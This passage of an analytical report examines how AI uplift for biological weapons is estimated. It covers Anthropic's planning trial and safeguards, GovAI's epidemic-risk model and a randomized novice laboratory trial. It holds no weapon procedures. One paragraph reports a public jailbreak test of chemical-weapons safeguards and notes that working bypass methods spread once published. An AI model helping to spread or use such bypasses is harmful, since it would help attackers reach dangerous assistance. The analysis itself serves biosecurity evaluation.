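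A rubric adds up points, but an attack needs every necessary part to work. Anthropic reported that all participants, including those who used Opus 4, made critical failures. The same two scores can therefore support very different conclusions about how likely a plan is to work.

| How to read the scores | Without AI | With Opus 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is the chance that the whole plan works | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
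| The score is the chance of getting each of five necessary parts right | 0.1% | 9.9% | about 100 |
| One critical failure ruins a plan | 0% | 0% | none |

Anthropic acknowledged this gap, writing that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world and that its best estimates "rely on a probabilistic model". Anthropic was therefore still combining probabilities, but the card does not give the model's stages or numbers, so readers cannot check how 2.8 follows from it.

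Two other results in the card show how multiplying test scores can go wrong. In one test, a design had to meet two requirements at once. All the models could produce designs that met one requirement or the other, but none produced a design that met both. Multiplying the separate success rates for the two requirements would have predicted some complete successes.

Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. On one long multi-step task, Opus 4 scored 0.72 for succeeding at least once in five attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, a single attempt would succeed about 22% of the time. The appropriate figure for a chain of stages depends on whether an attacker can recognize the successful attempt. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers. Anthropic decided that the average was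 fairer because an attacker could not tell which answers were right.

### Safeguards as another stage

Anthropic did not publish an estimate of total risk. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the risk of AI helping someone build a biological weapon "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". The company therefore set itself the mostly qualitative standard of identifying the most likely ways a model could help an attacker and putting significant obstacles in front of them.

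Safeguards add a stage in which the attacker has to get the model to help at all. Anthropic expected that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so this stage comes before every other stage at which AI might be useful. If a safeguard leaves one attacker in a hundred with sustained help, and the others do no better than they would have without AI, the extra risk from the model falls to a hundredth of what it was, whatever the remaining probabilities are.

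However, attackers' chances of getting past the safeguards are not independent. In a public test of an earlier version, which used questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Even a few successes matter, because people can publish a method that works, and every attacker who finds it then passes the stage. Anthropic named this as its most important threat and pays people who report working methods to the company.

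Other developers gave outsiders even less information. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists a trial for Anthropic but none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. It evidently leaves out OpenAI's 2024 study and a text-based trial that Meta ran for its Llama 3 model. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that automatically graded quizzes made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They argued that a model that fails a quiz probably adds little risk, but that a high score is hard to interpret. They still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified.

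### Judgments in 2026

In a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again listed the May 2025 ratio of 2.53 as its evidence from the planning trial, noting that it had run the trial on Opus 4 and had not repeated it. Newer models at least as capable as Opus 4 get the stricter safeguards automatically, so Anthropic saves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the safeguards. The ratio for the strongest models is therefore unknown. The report also calls 2.8 the "ASL-3 threshold" and leaves out the higher cut-off of 5.

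Anthropic could not estimate from strong test results how much its models would help an attacker working on a complex project for months. It did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on know-how, and it could test only on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. It still judged that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible", relying heavily on the safeguards. Its report cites a 2025 model from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which does multiply probabilities, for the view that AI could materially raise the likelihood of an attack.

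By mid-2026 Anthropic was sorting its models by whether they could help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) or novel ones (CB-2). In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, Anthropic (2026) treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the same category in July. It judged that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how far that judgment held.

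These categories involve no multiplication. A cut-off like 2.8 would not work for CB-2 anyway, because CB-2 concerns teams that already have money and skilled people, and their success rates may be too high to rise by that factor. A faster or cheaper route might still lead them to try something they would otherwise have abandoned. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, Anthropic asked whether the model could replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers, and concluded that it did not reach CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of that conclusion, points out that it depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. Such tests are slow to repeat, and new models were coming out every few weeks.

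### Hands-on know-how

Whether a better plan leads to more attacks depends largely on the laboratory work. Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognizing by eye when a process has reached the right point. If novices can gain this skill only through practice, a chatbot's advice may help them plan an attack but not do the laboratory work.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, December 2025) argues that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than safety assessments assume. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Brent and McKelvey also examined past efforts to write down laboratory procedures for viruses and identified the elements of success that a language model can describe. After questioning three AI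 models from 2024 about a test task in virology, they report that the models gave accurate guidance. They conclude that assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

The Norwegian's case shows that a determined person could acquire practical skill without AI, but his work was in chemistry, and one success does not show how many others failed. The conversations show that a model can give correct instructions, but not that an untrained person could follow them.

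Aidan Peppin and several co-authors have found the evidence of AI risk thin, and so have scholars of past weapons programmes. Ho and Berg report two objections from sceptics of the developers' tests, that written tests cannot measure skill people learn by doing and that they barely address how hard it is to get a well-equipped laboratory without attracting notice. Ho and Berg thought the first objection somewhat overstated, because expert virologists do not seem to rank such skill clearly above other bottlenecks.

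Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many believe. With eight people and easy procedures, the result can be no more than a hint. Because everyone did well, there was also little room for Claude to help.

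An invented set of 1,000 attempts shows what each position implies for the end-to-end probability. People with laboratory training make 100 of the attempts. They can all write a sound plan without help, and they then succeed in the laboratory 20% of the time. Untrained people make the other 900, and 150 of them can write a sound plan without AI, compared with 530 with it. In total, 25% of the attempts pass the planning stage without AI and 63% with it, which matches Anthropic's two scores, treated here as pass rates.

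| Assumption about untrained people in the laboratory | Their success rate without AI | With AI | Successes without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how is a strong barrier and AI cannot lower it | 1% | 1% | 21.5 | 25.3 | 1.2 |
| Know-how was never a strong barrier | 10% | 10% | 35 | 73 | 2.1 |
| Know-how is a strong barrier but AI lowers it | 1% | 5% | 21.5 | 46.5 | 2.2 |

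If the sceptics are right, AI leads to two and a half times as many sound plans but only 1.2 times as many successes, because nearly all the people with the extra plans fail in the laboratory. The laboratory success rate among people with a sound plan therefore falls from 8.6% to 4.0%. An analyst who applied the old rate to the larger number of plans would get 54 successes instead of 25. Multiplying the original number of successes by the increase in sound plans makes the same mistake.

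Brent and McKelvey's position brings the total much closer to the planning ratio. AI roughly doubles the number of successes whether practical skill was never a strong barrier or is a real barrier that a model can talk people through, but the number before AI is higher in the first case. The two cases can't be distinguished by the ratio alone, so a trial has to report how untrained people do in the laboratory both with and without AI, as a randomized trial with novices did in 2026.

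## The 2025 GovAI model of lone attackers and epidemics

The 2025 GovAI model that Anthropic cited uses the result of a laboratory trial to estimate a yearly risk. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025) assumed that, in a trial, AI help had enabled ten more science graduates in every hundred to make a known virus. He also assumed that AI could help people write attack plans that a panel of security experts rated satisfactory. On those assumptions, he estimated that AI would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0%.

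In the model, a lone attacker means one to five people who are not taking orders from a state or terrorist organization, and an epidemic means an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti regards the results as closer to a lower bound on total biological risk.

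The model multiplies six numbers: the number of people, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also manage the rest of the operation, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. It does this for three groups and adds the results.

### The inputs

Among people who could afford the equipment, the three groups are those with a doctorate in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (called graduates below), and everyone else. The table shows the central values from Righetti's detailed tables, with an arrow where he changed a value for the AI case.

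| | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Operational success, given laboratory success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Epidemic, given a release | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

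The numbers of people also come from multiplying estimates. For the PhDs, Righetti started with about 2,600 new American doctorates a year and multiplied by 16 for the year groups still of working age, discounted for outdated skills. He then multiplied by 0.6 for the share with enough money and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives just under 90,000, which he raised to 150,000 after checking it against private estimates.

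The evidence on laboratory success was much weaker. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their specialism, and others thought most novices could manage. A published estimate by 12 experts put the chance of success at 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals and 0% to 5% for novices. A larger survey, described below, implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates. He settled on 20% and 1%.

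To estimate how often people would make an attempt, defined as at least a month of serious effort, he looked at comparable events. Known cases of people seeking biological weapons suggested a rate of about 0.01 a year per million graduates. He also used plots to assassinate the US president, which his main table puts at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, and his appendix at one per 400 million. The appendix is right, because 32 plots among an average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years is one per 430 million person-years, or about 0.002 per million. His rate for graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between the two comparisons if the assassination figure is 0.1, but is higher than both if it is 0.002. He does not say how much weight he gave the assassination figure.

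Another check also suggests that the rates may be too high. Multiplied by the number of people, they imply about 19 attempts by PhDs and graduates over 30 years, but he judged from the known cases that about two such people might have pursued an epidemic weapon in that time. He thinks the databases miss many plots, since the authorities do not publicize every one and people who give up leave no record.

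### Group by group

Righetti counts the capable people first and then multiplies by the yearly rate of trying. The order of multiplication doesn't change the result, and multiplying the initiation rate by the end-to-end probability makes the groups easier to compare.

| Group | Attempts a year | End-to-end probability | Epidemics a year | Attempts with AI | End-to-end with AI | Epidemics a year with AI |
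|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.045 | 2.6% | 0.117% | 0.045 | 5.2% | 0.234% |
| Graduates | 0.6 | 0.052% | 0.031% | 1.2 | 0.57% | 0.686% |
| Others | 2 | 0.0026% | 0.005% | 4 | 0.052% | 0.208% |
| All | 2.6 | 0.058% | 0.153% | 5.2 | 0.22% | 1.13% |

Without AI, the PhDs make fewer than 2% of the attempts but account for 76% of the risk. With AI, the graduates account for 61% of the risk, the PhDs for 21% and the others for 18%. Each graduate is still far less likely to succeed than a PhD, but there are more than a hundred times as many graduates, and AI multiplies their chance of laboratory success by eleven while only doubling the PhDs'.

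The table's baseline matches the published 0.15%. Its AI result is 1.13%, slightly above the published 1.05%, and its inputs imply 1.13 million capable people, while Righetti reports 981,000. His figures come from 100,000 simulated draws from a range around each input, so they can differ from the product of the central values.

His tables are also inconsistent with each other. The summary table gives the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped" as 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other two groups, but the detailed table shows that these are meant to be success rates. A reader who took the label literally would use 33% for PhDs and 67% for the others. The total would be almost exactly the same, 0.17% either way on the summary table's figures, but the PhDs' share of the baseline risk would fall from 70% to 36%, and graduates would account for the largest share.

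The operational rate for graduates and others is also uncertain, because Righetti raises it to 50% in the text but lists it as 26% in the table beside it. The table's counts of capable people in these two groups, 100,000 and 49,000, fit 50%, but its total of 89,000 for all three groups fits only 26%. The 26% may come from the geometric midpoint of his range, 10% to 70%. Using 50% instead would raise the baseline only from 0.15% to 0.19%, because PhDs account for most of it, but would raise the AI estimate from 1.1% to nearly 2%.

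The trial result that defines the AI case accounts for only part of the increase. Raising the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% alone increases the yearly chance from 0.15% to 0.47%. Righetti then doubled the graduates' rate of trying, because he reasoned that more people would make the attempt if they knew that AI had improved their odds. This raises the yearly chance to 0.81%. Doubling the PhDs' laboratory success adds 0.12 percentage points, and the changes for the other groups add 0.20.

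The effect of the doubled rate depends on the rise in laboratory success. At the old 1% success rate, twice as many attempts by graduates would have added only 0.03 points. Righetti shows the same interaction with larger changes. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, leaves the yearly toll below 10,000 deaths, and raising only their rate of trying, to one per million, leaves it below 33,000. Making both changes takes it above 100,000. He warns that leaving out such effects could lead to a large underestimate. The effects are also hard to measure, since a laboratory trial can't show how many more people would want to start an epidemic. Three of his reviewers left the rate of trying unchanged in the AI case, one of them because raising it seemed "too speculative".

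How much AI multiplies the risk depends heavily on how often PhDs attempt an attack. Righetti's central value is 0.3 per million a year, with a range of 0.03 to 3. At 3, PhDs pose so much risk without AI that AI multiplies the total by only 2.7. At 0.03, the same as the graduates' rate without AI, it multiplies the total by 19. Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalized, and two thought they were more likely.

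### The ranges and the reviewers

Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% a year without AI, or one epidemic every 5,000 years to one every 70 years. With AI, the range is 0.15% to about 13%. The top of the first range is higher than the central estimate in the second, but this does not mean AI might have no effect, because most of the uncertainty is common to both estimates. If attackers with and without AI tried ten times as often as he assumed, both estimates would be about ten times too low, but the ratio between them would still be about seven.

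He reports about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, and values the extra 12,000 at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of $8.75 million per life. These death figures are medians, the middle results of his simulations. Multiplying the 0.15% probability of an epidemic by an average of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 rather than 2,000, because a small number of enormous epidemics pull the average upwards. "Expected deaths" normally means the average, which is the figure to use when comparing the cost of a safeguard with the lives it would save.

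If the simulated results are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as his choice of distributions suggests, their ranges imply averages about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year without AI and close to 60,000 with it. The extra deaths with AI would then be nearer 50,000 than 12,000. The average probability of an epidemic is also higher than the median, at about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it. The averages make it much clearer than the medians do that AI help at this level would cause "severe harm", which OpenAI's safety framework defines as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

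Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. The reviewers included Gary Ackerman, who studies unconventional weapons, Rocco Casagrande, who founded the firm that wrote OpenAI's 2024 tasks, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written on how people exaggerate biological threats. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and gave a range for each input. They then saw the product of their own inputs and gave a final estimate, which could differ from it.

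The median reviewer put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1% without AI (range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (range 0.1% to 3.3%). The median estimates of deaths were 2,000 a year without AI and 8,000 with it. The experts alone estimated a threefold rise in the chance of an epidemic, from 0.2% to 0.6%. They thought AI would increase the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, far fewer than Righetti's 981,000. The web page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents the rise from 0.1% to 0.6% as the author's own conclusion, but in the full report those are the reviewers' figures.

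The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates before making their own, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it looks. Righetti acknowledges this and says he accepted the risk of anchoring them to give them more information. The reviewers' individual answers were far apart, and in several cases two reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap.

### Success at one stage as evidence about the next

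Several readers of an early draft pointed out that laboratory success and operational success are probably correlated, because both depend on ability and determination. Righetti therefore estimated operational success among people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, as the chain rule requires. He estimated the rate for novices in general at about 20% and used his judgment to adjust it upwards. He left out a formal correlation term to keep the model easy to follow and change. He noted that if people succeed in the laboratory mostly by luck, their success is weak evidence of their other abilities, so the adjustment should be small.

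An invented split of the graduates shows how large it might be.

| | Share of graduates | Laboratory success | Operational success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 5% | 16% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 95% | 0.2% | 18% |
| All graduates | 100% | 1% | 20% |

Four out of five graduates who succeed in the laboratory are skilled, so the operational success rate among all who succeed there is 52%, not 20%. That is close to the 50% in Righetti's text. A smaller gap between the two kinds of graduate would give a rate closer to the 26% in his table.

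Suppose AI help raises laboratory success to 60% for skilled graduates and 8.4% for everyone else, or 11% overall, as in the AI case. Most of those who succeed in the laboratory are then ordinary graduates, and the operational success rate among all who succeed there falls from 52% to 29%. The number of graduates who pass both stages therefore rises about six-fold instead of eleven-fold.

Righetti saw this problem. In his AI case, AI also helps with planning, which should raise operational success, and he assumed that this increase cancels the drop. His operational rates are therefore the same with and without AI, even though one of the two thresholds that define the AI case concerns operational planning. The assumption is reasonable, but he offers no evidence for it. In the example above, planning help would have to raise the rate from 29% back to 52%.

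He used a calculation to account for another kind of dependence. People who keep trying for longer are more likely to succeed, so he estimated how many would persist. From case studies of past plots, surveys, and data on diets and New Year's resolutions, he concluded that about half of those still trying give up each time the length of the effort doubles. Of the people who put in a month of effort, 32% would still be trying at three months, 16% at six and 8% at a year.

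To show why this matters, he gives an example with ten would-be attackers. Eight give up after a month, with a 10% chance of success each, and two last three months, with a 50% chance each. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. If AI lets people do in one month what used to take three, all ten have a 50% chance and the expected number rises to 5. Faster progress makes the biggest difference when most people give up early.

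The same reasoning suggests that the 11% in the AI case may be too high. The survey's median respondent put a graduate's chance of success at 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Weighted by how many people last that long, these give an overall rate of about 1%, which is Righetti's baseline. In his AI case, AI raises success by ten percentage points in a three-month trial. By his figures, 68% of attackers would have given up by then. If AI adds ten points only for those who last three months, the graduates' overall rate rises to 4.2% instead of 11%, and the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The higher figures would be right if AI also let people succeed in much less than three months, or if visible progress kept them from giving up.

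Righetti used the same probability of an epidemic, about 20%, for every group. He multiplied a 40% chance that some known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose such a virus, and an 80% chance that it would then spread, and rounded up from 16%. Both the experts and the superforecasters who reviewed his work thought the probability should differ between groups. If it were 30% for PhDs and 10% for everyone else, the yearly risk in the AI case would rise about four-fold instead of seven-fold.

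The 40% also differs from the other numbers because it describes a fact about existing viruses that is the same for every attacker. If no known virus would work, every attempt in the model fails, however many people AI helps. The survey's answers on this point formed two clusters, so the average of 40% may describe almost nobody's view.

### Two naive checks

Righetti checked his judgments against calculations that do treat steps as independent. For laboratory success, he counted 14 hard steps in a procedure and used an error rate from a study of 9,830 surgical operations, in which mistakes led to complications about 3% of the time. If each step succeeds with probability 0.97, all 14 succeed with probability 0.97¹⁴, or 65%. He took this as an upper limit even for PhDs, since the procedure is presumably harder than surgery.

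He listed four challenges for operational success. A standard method for estimating human error gives a failure rate of about 30% for new and complex tasks. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.7⁴ = 0.24, which he rounded to 25%.

In a footnote he warns that such calculations give too low a probability, because a surgeon who has completed ten operations without a mistake is probably better than average and so more likely to succeed in the eleventh. The size of the error depends on how hard the steps are. If half of surgeons make mistakes in 1% of operations and half in 5%, the chance of 14 successes in a row is 68%, compared with 65% from multiplying the average success rate. If half of attackers have a 0.9 chance of passing each operational challenge and half have 0.5, the chance of passing all four is 36%, compared with 24%.

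The checks are also very sensitive to how an analyst divides the work. The same laboratory procedure can be described as 14 complex steps or about 100 routine actions. The human-error method gives experts a 16% failure rate on complex tasks and 2% on routine ones, so their chance of completing the procedure is similar either way, at 9% for the 14 steps and 13% for the 100 actions. According to the same method, novices make about four times as many errors, which lowers their chance to less than one in a million for the 14 steps and 0.02% for the 100 actions. Other comparisons give novices a much higher chance of success. It is 20% based on the error rate of people doing an ultrasound scan for the first time, and 85% based on the accident rate of inexperienced glider pilots.

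Righetti's 1% for graduates is about 40 times the 0.02%. Differences between graduates could explain the whole gap. If one in ten made errors as rarely as an expert, and the group's average error rate was still 8%, then 1.3% of all the graduates would complete the 100 actions. The comparisons, which he describes as a sanity check, range from almost zero to 85%, so they can support nearly any estimate. A trial with real novices would be far better evidence, and he wrote that such studies could change his conclusions.

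He also warned his reviewers about the multiple-stage fallacy by name, using laboratory and operational success as the example, but this did not help all of them. One reviewer wrote that laboratory and operational success were "too intertwined" to condition one on the other. Another pointed out that a good scientist may be terrible at keeping secrets, so the correlation could be weak. A third said that the process seemed to compound errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

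### Asking about the whole event

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict uncertain events, surveyed 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters in 2025. Bridget Williams led the survey and Righetti worked on it. Respondents estimated the probability of whole events directly, so nobody had to multiply stage probabilities to get a total. They also answered questions about separate parts of an attack, and Righetti drew on those answers for his inputs. Unlike his eleven reviewers, the respondents had not seen his estimates.

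Righetti reports that the survey's answers were roughly similar to his result for a more severe scenario, in which AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. In that scenario the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1.3% and the median toll is 52,000 deaths. This similarity gives the model some support, though he had already used the same people's answers to help choose several inputs.

The survey answers about individual inputs are harder to reconcile with Righetti's model. Respondents thought that about one PhD in 100,000, and one non-expert in ten million, would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon. Those rates are 33 times and 3 times the ones Righetti used. With those rates and the survey's 11% and 1% for laboratory success, his formula gives a yearly chance of about 2.2% with no AI help. That is 15 times his baseline and higher than his result for the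 severe scenario with AI.

So if the respondents' answers about the whole event were close to his, their answers about the parts implied a much higher risk than they believed. Mueller's list of barriers had the opposite problem, because moderate guesses at many stages produced a tiny total. In the survey, most of the excess comes from a single input that should be extremely small. People can't easily tell one in 100,000 from one in three million by intuition, and the result is proportional to whichever figure they pick. Combining medians from different people may also give a result that no one person would endorse.

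Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question, because two gave answers equivalent to one person in 1,000. He treated the survey's rates as an upper limit and relied more on historical comparisons. That seems right, although the gap also shows how much the final figure depends on his judgment about how often people would try.

Question wording also affected the estimate of operational success. The median expert thought only 10% of graduates could obtain the controlled material an attack would require, but the question was about any graduate, not just those who had already succeeded in the laboratory. Righetti therefore treated 10% as a lower limit for his conditional probability.

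### Models with explicit dependence

Other researchers have proposed building the links between stages into the model instead of adjusting for them by hand. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity, with arrows leading to it from the quantities it directly depends on. Each point has a probability for every combination of values of those quantities.

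The invented split between skilled and ordinary graduates is a small Bayesian network in which skill affects both laboratory and operational success. Learning that a graduate has succeeded in the laboratory raises the probability that the graduate is skilled from 5% to 81%, which makes the probability of operational success 52%. If AI changes the laboratory figures, the network automatically changes the 52% to 29%. Righetti's division by education works the same way, since education affects how often people try and how likely they are to pass each stage. But within each education group, he has to make the adjustment himself.

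*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, recommends networks for attacks in which later stages depend on earlier ones, and uses a cyberattack as its example. It contrasts networks with simpler models, including some in the style of FAIR, a common framework for estimating cybersecurity risk, which often treat the variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Modelers can also update all the connected probabilities in a network when they get new evidence, such as a test of an AI system or a real incident.

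The working examples of Bayesian networks for modeling AI misuse are in cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each of its attack scenarios as a Bayesian network, partly to make the assumptions about dependence visible. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to decide how much AI-related cyber risk is too much, and calls their use in managing AI risk "underexplored".

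Two other papers describe methods for modeling AI risk in general. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how AI at different levels of capability would change each number in a model. The same experts estimate every number, because having thought about one helps them judge the next. This should make conditional estimates easier to give, but a mistaken belief about attackers can then affect every stage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists the copula as a tool for that problem. A copula is a formula that links uncertain quantities so that, for example, high values of one tend to occur with high values of another.

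GovAI's model, the only one in this group that covers biology, handles dependence between laboratory and operational success by judgment. Converting it into a network would require more probabilities. For graduates alone, a network with two skill levels needs five numbers for the two stages, compared with two under independence, and nobody has measured the skills of would-be attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists the difficulty of filling in the probabilities among the main limits on networks, along with the computing effort for large ones. DHS faced a similar problem when dependence between stages meant it had to fill in 153,000 probabilities.

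A trial could supply some of the missing numbers if it followed the same novices through several steps and recorded who passed each one.

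## A randomized laboratory trial of single steps and the full sequence

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked on a series of laboratory tasks, with or without AI help, and researchers recorded who completed each one. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Righetti, who built the GovAI model, was one of the senior authors. Earlier laboratory studies of AI help had involved ten people or fewer.

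Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

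The tasks used low-risk materials and resembled parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers called three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) the core sequence. The other two were a warm-up in handling liquids and a measurement exercise.

### Results for each task

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task, and the counts below are calculated from those rates and the size of each group.

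| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| Measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

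The researchers chose the last row as their main result before the trial began. The AI group did slightly worse on it but better on four of the five separate tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group's lead on that task was significant, at 80% to 63%. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

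### The product against the observed rate

Because the same people attempted all the tasks, the trial can be used to test directly whether success on each task is independent of success on the others. In the internet group, multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives 0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118 = 0.012, or about one of the group's 76 people, but five people completed all three.

| | Internet only | With AI |
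|---|---|---|
| Product of the three core rates | 1.2% (0.9 people) | 2.0% (1.5 people) |
| Product of the rates for DNA and virus only | 2.2% (1.7 people) | 2.8% (2.2 people) |
| Observed for all three | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The simple product is 5.5 times too low for the internet group and 2.7 times too low for the AI group. Some of that gap arises because the trial required participants to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. Anyone who completed the virus task had therefore already passed the cell task, so multiplying by the cell rate counts that requirement twice. The second row of the table omits the cell rate.

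Even then, the product predicts about four successes in the two groups together, and there were nine. If completing the DNA task were unrelated to completing the virus task, nine or more people would complete both only about 0.4% of the time. In the internet group, 18% of all participants assembled the DNA correctly, compared with at least five of the nine who produced the virus.

Dropout explains little of the link, although people who stopped coming were likely to fail everything. Among the 64 people in each group who attended at least 35 sessions, the same calculation predicts 4.4 successes instead of 3.8, still about half the number observed. Differences in ability are a better explanation. When Hong and colleagues compared statistical models, those that gave each participant a skill level predicted held-out results much better than those that treated the tasks separately. People who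 scored higher on a reasoning test were also more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The researchers expected some dependence between the tasks when they calculated how many people to recruit. Their pilot estimates of success without AI were 53%, 58.5% and 42% for the three core tasks, which multiply to 13%. They assumed a moderate correlation of 0.40 between growing cells and producing the virus, which raised the expected success rate for the full sequence to 18.8%. They assumed no correlation with the DNA task, but the results suggest there was one.

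The trial supplied the starting materials for the virus task, so a mistake in the DNA task could not spoil the virus. In a real project, errors would carry forward and make the stages depend on one another in ways this trial could not measure. Participants worked on several tasks at once within a fixed eight weeks, so time spent on one left less for the others. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so 6.6% is far from an end-to-end probability for an attack.

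### Four people against five

The trial had a low chance of detecting a real effect on the full sequence (low statistical power) because only nine people completed it. Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, and two fewer would have changed it to 0.39. The 95% interval around 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. For growing cells, where 95 people succeeded, the interval is narrower, from 0.97 to 1.62.

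Any endpoint that requires several successes in a row has this problem. Each added stage reduces the number of people who finish the sequence, but researchers must still recruit and supervise the same number.

The researchers planned for 75 people per group, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. The actual success rates were much lower. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.4%, the chance would have been 73%. By the original planning standard, detecting the smaller rise would take about 440 people per group.

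The trial was still large enough to give evidence about very large effects. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher. This excludes the ten-point rise in Righetti's AI case, although his case concerned a real virus, science graduates and a three-month trial.

To get more information from the same participants, the researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The steps within each task are in order, so anyone who reaches the fifth has also passed the first four. A small early lead can therefore show up again at every later step, which makes 21 out of 22 much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. Using a model that took the order into account, the researchers estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task,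 that AI helped people get further.

### Cubing the estimate for one task

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one model. It allowed for differences in skill between participants and for AI to help more with some tasks than with others. For a "typical" new task of the same kind, the model estimated that success with AI would be 1.42 times as likely as without it, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit happens to match the one for the observed sequence.)

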